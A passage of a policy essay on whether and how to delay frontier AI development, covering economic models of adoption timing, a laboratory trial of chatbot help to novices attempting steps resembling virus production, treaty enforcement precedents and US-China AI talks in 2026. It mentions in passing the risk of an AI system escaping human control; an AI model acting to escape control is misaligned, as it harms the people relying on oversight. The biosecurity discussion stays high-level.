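Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster, but nobody knows in advance whether it will. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is greater the more advanced the technology has become.

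Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one. Suppose people initially think there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and that if it is, it strikes at an average rate of once in ten years. After ten quiet years, their estimate should fall to about 8 per cent, and after twenty to about 3 per cent. The best plan is to adopt the technology first in the sectors where it could do least harm and extend it to others as confidence grows, usually slowly at first and then faster.

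Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption. Faster improvement means that a disaster would do more damage, and that more of the benefits lie further in the future, so a short wait loses only a small part of them. Their formula limits how much damage a sector may risk. The table applies it to the beliefs above and some further invented figures: the new technology starts out 50 per cent better, the old one improves by 1 per cent a year, people discount the future at 5 per cent a year, and a sector that has switched has an even chance of being stuck with the new technology.

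| Yearly improvement in the new technology | Limit at the start | Limit after ten years without a disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 per cent | 1.3 times the sector's output | 2.9 times |
| 4 per cent | 1.2 times | 2.1 times |

Acemoglu and Lensman report that the best pace of adoption can be very slow in a numerical example using figures they consider reasonable. They assume that after a disaster the harm exceeds the benefit in every sector that uses the technology. The case for waiting is weaker if the harms are milder.

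In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. The best remedy is a tax that differs between sectors. If governments can't implement one, they can still do some good by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about a technology's dangers at the same rate however few sectors have adopted it. An obvious objection is that people learn about those dangers by using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widely used. That is a reasonable defence of slow adoption, but not of a ban on research. A treaty that stopped studies like Maiwald's test of virus filters would make people wait without learning much.

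### Growth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming richer. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, about five times the usual American rate, but that each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. He calls these risk figures "completely made up".

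To compare the two, he uses American estimates that value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent risk of losing a year of life therefore costs 6 per cent of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10 per cent gain, so people should go ahead. At a 2 per cent risk, the cost rises to 12 per cent and they should stop immediately.

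If they go ahead, they get richer, and life becomes more valuable to them compared with further consumption. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the risk then costs as much as the growth brings. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value:

- If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, people should continue for 40 years. They end up 55 times richer, if they survive, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way.
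- If extra consumption loses value faster, so that well-being has a ceiling, they should stop after four and a half years. They are then 57 per cent richer and have run a 4 per cent risk.

In the second case, even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better than it is for an average American today. Economists express the difference as a number called relative risk aversion, which is 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. Many economists prefer values above 1.

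Jones then changes the set-up to a single gamble, taken once, and calculates the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| Relative risk aversion | AI brings 10 per cent growth | AI brings unlimited consumption at once | AI brings 10 per cent growth and halves the death rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives change the answer much more than greater wealth does, except in the first row. Extra wealth matters less once people have most of the things they want to buy, but a second century of life is worth nearly as much to them as the first. If AI halves the death rate, people gain years of life, which is also what they would lose in an extinction. So a government that believes AI will mainly make people richer should be very cautious, but one that expects it to cure cancer and heart disease can rationally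 accept several times the risk.

These calculations leave out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, which is the purpose of a delay. Jones accepts this and replies that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling, after which his cut-offs apply. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to its model. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses, and said that with the error corrected, a pause did turn out to be optimal in some cases. A policy should not depend on the exact length of delay calculated from such a model.

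Another objection is that Jones treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. The danger to each person is the same, but if a tenth die, the survivors can have children and rebuild. Jones concedes that anyone who cares about this may want lower cut-offs.

### The deaths that delay would allow

About 170,000 people die every day. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who spent much of his career warning about extinction, now makes these deaths central to his argument about when to build superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he argues that building it is like a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only the interests of people already alive.

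In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would bring life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching it raises average life expectancy if the chance of success times 1,400 exceeds 40, which is true for any risk of failure below 97 per cent. The cut-off is this high mainly because the assumed gain in lifespan is so large. If success added only 20 years, the cut-off would fall to 33 per cent.

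A choice between now and never is unrealistic, so Bostrom also lets safety research reduce the risk while people wait. These are some of the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, before he adjusts for quality of life or for people's preference for the near future:

| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
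| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay makes sense only when the starting risk is high and safety research moves at a moderate pace. If the research is very slow, waiting gains little, and if it is very fast, a short delay is enough.

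The break-even rule explains why the best wait in the second row is eight months. A 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth in the first year drops by 2 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, everyone has the same 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, so 2.5 per cent of people die during that year. Each of them loses a roughly 80 per cent chance of a very long life, so the total loss is also about 2 points. The gain and the loss nearly cancel out, so the best wait is short.

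But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. People die about three times as fast in the model as they do in reality, where most of those now alive are decades from death. With the real figure, a year's delay loses about 0.6 points instead of 2, and Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about eleven years instead of eight months. Eleven years is somewhat too long, because today's population would die faster as it aged. Still, his own count of deaths supports a wait of several years in this case.

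Bostrom's critics mostly attack his decision to leave out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom writes that most people care about more than their own lifespan, and that nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

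Whether a delay is worthwhile can depend on whether we count future generations or only people alive today. If humanity could have 10,000 more good years, a one-year delay would lose 0.01 per cent of the value at stake, so it would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by 0.02 percentage points. Bostrom's earlier work counted future generations and found that even very long delays could be justified.

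He replied to readers that he doesn't claim the narrower view is correct, only that it may be one part of a more plausible ethics and that it helps to work out the parts one at a time. On who should decide, he answered that a patient makes the final choice about an operation but still benefits from an analysis of the odds. Both replies are fair for a philosophy paper, but a government that cited the 97 per cent figure as a reason to press ahead would need to defend the assumption that people not yet born count for nothing.

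Bostrom's practical advice is also more cautious than his headline number. He would move quickly until the system exists and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn most about safety when they can test the system itself. Stopping research early would place the delay in years when safety work is less productive. It could also push the work into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. He thinks a worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, since the research could not continue in any country. A short, inspected halt to large training runs in the United States and China seems more practical to him.

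### What a laboratory trial found

The size of the danger is an assumption in all three models. There is now experimental evidence on one danger, that AI could help beginners make a virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, all of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

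The participants got a fully equipped laboratory but no instruction. They worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its published genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

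The chatbots did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of the chatbot group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, although chance could just about explain the gap. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

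That range is wide because so few participants completed the central tasks. The team had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the chatbot group to do so. At the low rates they saw, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that newer models could do.

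Suppose, for illustration, that without AI there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that a beginner causes a biological catastrophe. If AI multiplied that chance by 1.4, it would add 0.04 percentage points, and if AI multiplied it by 2.62, it would add about 0.16. Both increases are far below the one point needed to justify delaying all frontier research for a year, if the delay causes a 1 per cent loss. Either might justify a filter or a check on DNA orders that costs almost nothing. The trial didn't cover skilled attackers, cyberattacks or loss of control, so a case for a wide delay would have to rest on those risks.

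### How large are the benefits?

The benefits are at least as hard to estimate. Jones's halved death rate and Bostrom's 1,400 years are assumptions about what future systems might do. The 200 million predicted protein structures already exist, but a predicted structure is only an early step towards a medicine. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients around the world. If the trials are the bottleneck, delaying a model by a year may delay a drug by much less than a year.

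Medical researchers also grow cells and assemble DNA, and in the Boston trial the chatbot group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues suggest that trained scientists gain more than beginners because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. That raises the value of AI both to medicine and to any attacker with the same training.

### Who pays for waiting, and who pays for haste

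Many people differ greatly from the average. A 75-year-old with heart disease may not live to see a treatment that arrives ten years late, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for a safer version. Bostrom concludes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch. In Jones's model, too, poor people have more reason to accept the risk, because extra consumption is worth more to them. Some older people will still prefer to wait for their grandchildren's sake, though Bostrom thinks younger people's concern for their parents roughly balances this.

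But poor people gain from faster AI research only if the benefits reach them. A patient in Malawi who can't afford a new cancer drug faces the same risk of extinction as a shareholder in California and gets much less in return. Benefit sharing therefore affects how much risk a UN body could reasonably ask its poorer members to accept.

The people who decide when to launch have their own interests. Companies collect the profits from an early launch but bear only a fraction of the damage if it goes wrong. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors would accept a higher risk. Better safety techniques might even lead them to launch sooner, which would undo some of the added safety. Regulators can delay too long, since the public will blame them for a disaster they allowed,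 but hardly anyone will know which patients died because a drug came late.

### Does a narrow restriction escape the dilemma?

A narrow rule forgoes fewer benefits, so it can be worthwhile even if it makes only a small difference to safety. Suppose, again with assumed figures, that stopping all frontier research for a year would cut the risk by 0.8 points but lose 1 per cent of the value at stake, and so fail the test. A rule that held back only a tenth of the benefits and still achieved half of the safety would cut the risk by 0.4 points and lose 0.1 per cent of the value, so it would pass easily.

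But the rule has to cover the right tenth of the work. If it covered half of the useful work and only a tenth of the danger, we would lose 0.5 per cent of the benefit to reduce the risk by 0.08 points, which is a worse trade than stopping everything. Regulators have trouble drawing such lines, and past restrictions have sometimes driven researchers out of related work that nobody meant to stop.

Controls on new data about dangerous viruses come closest to improving safety without delaying useful research, since most medical research doesn't need those data. Limiting how long a restriction lasts can also help. A pause before a model gets access to the internet doesn't delay most research, and regulators can end it when the tests go well.

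Neither approach helps much if the danger comes from a system's general ability. Jones points out that AI powerful enough to raise living standards enormously is also the kind most likely to threaten human survival. If one system could both cure Alzheimer's disease and escape human control, banning certain research subjects could not prevent the escape without also blocking the cure. Governments would have to decide how long patients should wait for it.

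## Would the leading powers join, and would breaches be punished?

A government that makes its own patients wait for new medicines will want to know that rival countries are waiting too, and that any country that cheats will be punished. States have broken both the nuclear and the chemical weapons treaties, so there are past cases that show what follows a breach.

### What followed past breaches

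A treaty breach is punished only if someone detects it, an international body formally finds that it happened, and other states act on the finding. Wasil examined how the IAEA and the OPCW dealt with Iran, Syria and Russia. The table lists these steps separately for those cases and for North Korea.

| State | Detection | Formal finding | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea | 1992, from IAEA samples | IAEA board, April 1993 | First UN sanctions in October 2006, after a nuclear test |
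| Iran | 2002, when an opposition group revealed hidden sites | IAEA board, September 2005 | UN sanctions from December 2006 |
| Syria | Reports of chlorine attacks from 2014 | Joint UN and OPCW inquiry, August 2016 | Russia and China vetoed UN sanctions in 2017; Syria lost its vote in the OPCW in 2021 |
| Russia | 2024, when the United States accused it of using a choking agent in Ukraine | None | American sanctions |

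North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium from used fuel only once, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to inspect two waste sites, North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactors in return for fuel oil and two new reactors from an American-led group. That deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day, since it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993.

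The IAEA reported North Korea's breach to the Security Council within weeks, but the Council imposed no sanctions until the country tested a nuclear bomb, fourteen years after inspectors found the first evidence. By then, sanctions could no longer stop North Korea from building a bomb, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty was meant to prevent. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

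Iran's case went better for a while. Sanctions led Iran to negotiate, and under a deal that took effect in 2016 it cut back its nuclear work and accepted much closer inspection. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the deal and restored its sanctions because the first Trump administration thought Iran had given too little. Iran then expanded its enrichment again. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach for a second time. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined later that month.

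Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote about that war in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (2025). He likes the idea of such an agency and thinks chips would be easier to track than nuclear material. But he points out that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, and Iran was bombed anyway, so even universal agreement on an agency's findings may not settle how to respond to them.

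Inspectors also could not establish the most important fact, which was whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. They could measure its enriched uranium, but the United States and Israel still seem to have disagreed about what it had decided. Brundage expects AI inspectors to face the same difficulty. They could monitor the ten largest data centres, but might not notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because the feature was slowing its automated research.

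Governments may also have too little time to respond to a breach. The 2016 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to act if it broke the deal. Brundage thinks that the most dangerous steps in AI might take months, but that some could take hours or even seconds. The Security Council took four years to impose sanctions on Iran, the faster of the two nuclear cases.

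### The veto, and penalties that avoid it

The IAEA and the OPCW can suspend a member's privileges, but they rely on governments or the Security Council for anything harsher. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect its ally Syria. It has not yet needed a veto to protect itself, because no international body has formally found it responsible for using chemical weapons. The OPCW confirmed in November 2024 that samples from the Ukrainian front contained a riot-control gas, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids as a weapon, but it did not establish who had used it. Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's executive council in 2023 but remains a party to the convention.

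The UN Charter makes a Security Council member abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party, but not from votes on sanctions or force. The United States or China could therefore veto any penalty for its own AI research, or for research in a friendly country. Since 2022 the General Assembly has debated every veto within ten working days. The debate can embarrass the country that cast the veto, but it can't overturn the veto.

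The Iran nuclear deal included a way round the veto. If one of the parties complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to bring the sanctions back. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI treaty could copy this procedure for most states. But the United States and China would have to agree to it in advance, and neither is likely to accept penalties it couldn't block.

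Suppliers can also punish a state without the Council. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor, Canada ended its nuclear cooperation and the main exporters began to coordinate their controls. India had great difficulty buying reactors and uranium until the exporters made an exception for it in 2008. India kept its weapons, but the loss of supply slowed its programme and made it more expensive. A similar effect might be enough in AI if the aim is to gain time.

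The United States has already used much of this penalty against China. On 16 November 2026 it restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. A threat to cut off chips does little to deter a country that already can't buy them, so the United States would first have to offer to restore some access. China could impose a similar penalty, as it did during the 2025 tariff dispute when it restricted exports of rare earths, which many electronics need.

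### What Washington and Beijing fear

Each government fears that the other's research will produce a decisive military or economic lead, or cause an accident that crosses the border, such as an AI agent attacking a foreign power grid. A limit on frontier research would reduce the risk of such accidents, but whether it reduces the risk of a decisive lead depends on who complies.

The United States and China would also give up different things. President Trump said in September that the United States led China by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" and that he would not slow down, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Under a limit, the United States would lose some of that lead and its companies would lose some of their profits. China would give up its chance to catch up, and inspectors would see data centres that it has good reason to hide from a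 country trying to restrict its access to chips. A freeze now would keep China behind the United States, and Stalin objected to Baruch's plan for a similar reason.

A small table with assumed numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose there are two countries, and unrestricted research by either one brings it 2 points of benefit but creates a danger that takes 3 points from each. If only one country ignores the limit, it also gains 4 points from its lead, and the other loses 4.

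| | China keeps the limit | China ignores the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States keeps the limit** | US 0, China 0 | US −7, China 3 |
| **United States ignores the limit** | US 3, China −7 | US −4, China −4 |

Both countries do better if both keep the limit than if neither does. But the United States scores higher by ignoring the limit whether China keeps it (3 instead of 0) or not (−4 instead of −7), and the same is true for China. A country does worst if it is the only one to keep the limit, because it falls behind and still bears the danger from its rival's research.

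Inspection changes this if it reveals a breach early enough for the other side to resume its own research before it falls behind. The cheat then scores −4 instead of 3. If there is a 40 per cent chance of this, cheating is still slightly worthwhile, with an average score of 0.2, but above about 43 per cent it isn't.

Access to chips can lower that figure. Suppose that China receives American chips worth 2 points for as long as it appears to comply, and loses them when a breach comes to light:

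| Chance that a breach comes to light in time | China's average score if it cheats, without chips (0 if it complies) | China's average score if it cheats, with chips (2 if it complies) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 5 |
| 40 per cent | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| 60 per cent | −1.2 | −0.4 |

The offer of chips lowers the break-even chance of detection to one in three, so China has reason to comply even if inspectors have only a 40 per cent chance of catching it. But the offer gives the United States no added reason to comply, since it already has the chips, and American officials would worry that China might use them to cheat on a larger scale. The closest equivalent China could offer in return is probably a steady supply of rare earths.

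Good inspection also isn't enough to get either country to restrict itself first. Even if every breach were detected immediately, the country that went first would be worse off until the other followed. That is a reason to begin with steps that a country can take alone with little disadvantage, such as giving a warning before a large training run. A country with a one-year lead could pause for a few months and still be ahead, though Trump draws the opposite conclusion from the same lead.

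The most important number in the example is the 3 points of danger. If each country's research took only half a point from each of them, both would score 1 with no restrictions and 0 under the limit, so they would have nothing to negotiate. Before he met Xi in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). A president who believes the danger is small has no reason to want a treaty, however well inspectors could check it. Evidence of danger, such as the findings of the UN's scientific panel, may therefore do more than better inspection to bring about an agreement.

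### What governments did in the autumn of 2026

The Security Council discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but its meeting on 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, the Center on International Cooperation reported. The meeting was a briefing, so members did not vote on any measure, but their speeches show how the five countries with a veto might vote on one. France, which called the meeting, urged states to write rules together within the UN and to strengthen safeguards and monitoring, according to Xinhua. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reported that Britain said it would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. China asked for stronger regulation and more international cooperation.

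The United States and Russia opposed outside control. Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, The Indian Express reported, and his adviser Kratsios repeated the point in the Council the next day. Russia's deputy ambassador said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control, and that any international dialogue had to be between governments and proceed by consensus. A binding Council order on AI research would need both countries to change their minds.

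The United States was more willing to deal with China directly. On 25 September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a separate channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A further exchange in the dialogue was planned by November. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel. It said only that it "respects the US side's wording" when it came to Trump's preferred name for the technology, Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported.

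The Greek site InfoCom noted that the announcement left out when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it and what each side would have to disclose. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* asked several American specialists what it might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, for example from an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach both leaders quickly.

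Triolo also explained that neither government can warn the other about an accident it hasn't heard of, so each would first need a law or some other system that makes its own companies report accidents. US officials were still considering compulsory reporting in the autumn. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

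In a speech reported on 11 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the AI dialogue with China had begun. He expected the two countries to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. That would bring the talks closer to research than a hotline does, but it wouldn't commit either government to using the methods they compare. Since then, neither government appears to have published an account of a working session.

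Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Xi asked for closer coordination on the safety risks of AI, but that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unsettled. The two also held their first joint meeting with President Putin. According to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026), the three leaders' declaration covered the risk of nuclear war, the spread of nuclear weapons and UN reform. Sputnik's summary of it lists nothing on AI. The three governments can evidently still agree on a text about a danger they all recognise. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

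### The Finnish and Norwegian appeal

Two days before the Council meeting, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks companies for compulsory tests before deployment and independent evaluation, and asks governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

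The list has 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland (its president and its prime minister), Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Türkiye
- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates

The text is not binding and does not specify where the thresholds would be, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. It also contains no request to slow or stop development. None of the five permanent members of the Security Council signed it. According to MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025), China signed a declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the United States and Britain refused to sign. China's absence this time is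 therefore more notable than the American one.

Both leaders seem flexible about the form. Stubb prefers a new UN body like the IAEA, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because it involves the UN. Støre hopes the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency will take up the idea, according to SBS's *20개국 "AI를 인간 통제하에" 선언…양대산맥 미·중은 빠져*, which cites a Politico interview. On 12 November Britain and Norway announced closer cooperation on AI, including its international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

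The Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch considers all this a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He would rather the EU and the United States enforced their existing laws, including those against hacking, with prison for executives and fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He is right about the delay, and those laws could have dealt with the break-ins of 2026. But they would apply only after an attack, and European courts can't do much about a laboratory in China.

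### Three ways to start

Governments could negotiate a universal treaty from the beginning, as Singapore's proposed convention would require. The United States and China could agree first and invite others to join. Or a coalition could begin without them. Earlier treaties give some idea of how long each might take:

| Route | Precedent | How long it took | Who stayed out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
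| Universal treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | 17 years, from a working group in 1980 to entry into force in 1997 | A handful of states |
| Agreement between two powers, then opened to others | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Four and a half years, from the first American draft in 1965 to 1970 | France and China until 1992; India, Israel and Pakistan altogether |
| Coalition without the leading powers | Landmine treaty | Two and a half years, from Canada's call in October 1996 to March 1999 | The United States, Russia and China |

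A universal treaty would most legitimately represent countries that build no frontier models but would suffer from an accident. It would also be the slowest option. The chemical weapons negotiators had to wait for the Cold War to end before the main powers would accept inspections, and AI may change more in two years than nerve gas did in seventeen. All three precedents took far longer than the one year Guterres has asked for, although the framework he wants need not be a treaty.

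The second route suits AI because the United States and China hold most of the computing power. In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The General Assembly then debated the text, obtained some changes and endorsed it by 95 votes to 4. The UN could play the same part for AI. The danger is that the two powers will write rules that suit themselves, as many countries think the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1968, and ask everyone else to sign. MIRI's draft treaty, with its two-member council, would be open to that complaint from the start.

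A coalition could start soonest, but it might bind only countries that pose little danger. Members may also leave if their neighbours stay out. Finland joined the landmine treaty in 2012 but left in January 2026 because it no longer wanted to observe a ban that neighbouring Russia had never accepted. An AI coalition would avoid this problem if it began with shared testing and incident reports, which put no member behind its rivals.

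A body that starts without the larger powers could still attract them later. Eight countries began drafting the IAEA's statute without the Soviet Union, which joined the talks in 1956. The agency opened in July 1957, three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it. Its founders could offer nuclear supplies, but of the five places that control the main steps in making AI chips, only the Netherlands signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but it would risk a serious quarrel with Washington if it used them to pressure American companies. A supply coalition called Pax Silica already exists. Its roughly 14 members include the United States, Japan, Britain, India and now Norway, according to Digital Watch's *Norway joins Pax Silica initiative to secure AI and semiconductor supply chains*. It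 aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, and sets no conditions on how safely members develop AI.

### Staff and money

The IAEA has about 2,500 employees and a regular budget of more than €400 million a year. It spends more than €150 million of that on inspections, which cover some 1,300 sites, or roughly €115,000 per site. The OPCW has about 500 employees and a budget of around €80 million a year.

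An AI agency would have far fewer sites to inspect than the IAEA but might need people at each of them all the time. There is a precedent in a 1987 missile treaty, under which up to 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. At €150,000 a year per inspector, posting ten at each of 100 large data centres would cost €150 million a year, about what the IAEA spends on all its inspections. Posting 30 at each site would cost €450 million, and equipment would add to either figure.

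This cost depends on the number of data centres and hardly at all on the number of member states. An agreement between the United States and China would need nearly as many inspectors as a universal treaty, though the two governments could supply them without a large secretariat. A universal body would also have to run an assembly, train regulators in poorer countries and probably share some of the technology, which could make it nearly as large as the whole IAEA. A coalition that only tested models and collected incident reports could be much smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute, which does much of this work for one country, has had a budget of about £66 million a year.

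Even the largest of these budgets is small compared with what Belfield expects a single frontier training run to cost. Recruitment may be harder than funding, because the agency would need people who understand frontier models well enough to catch a company hiding something, and the companies pay such people far more than the UN does.
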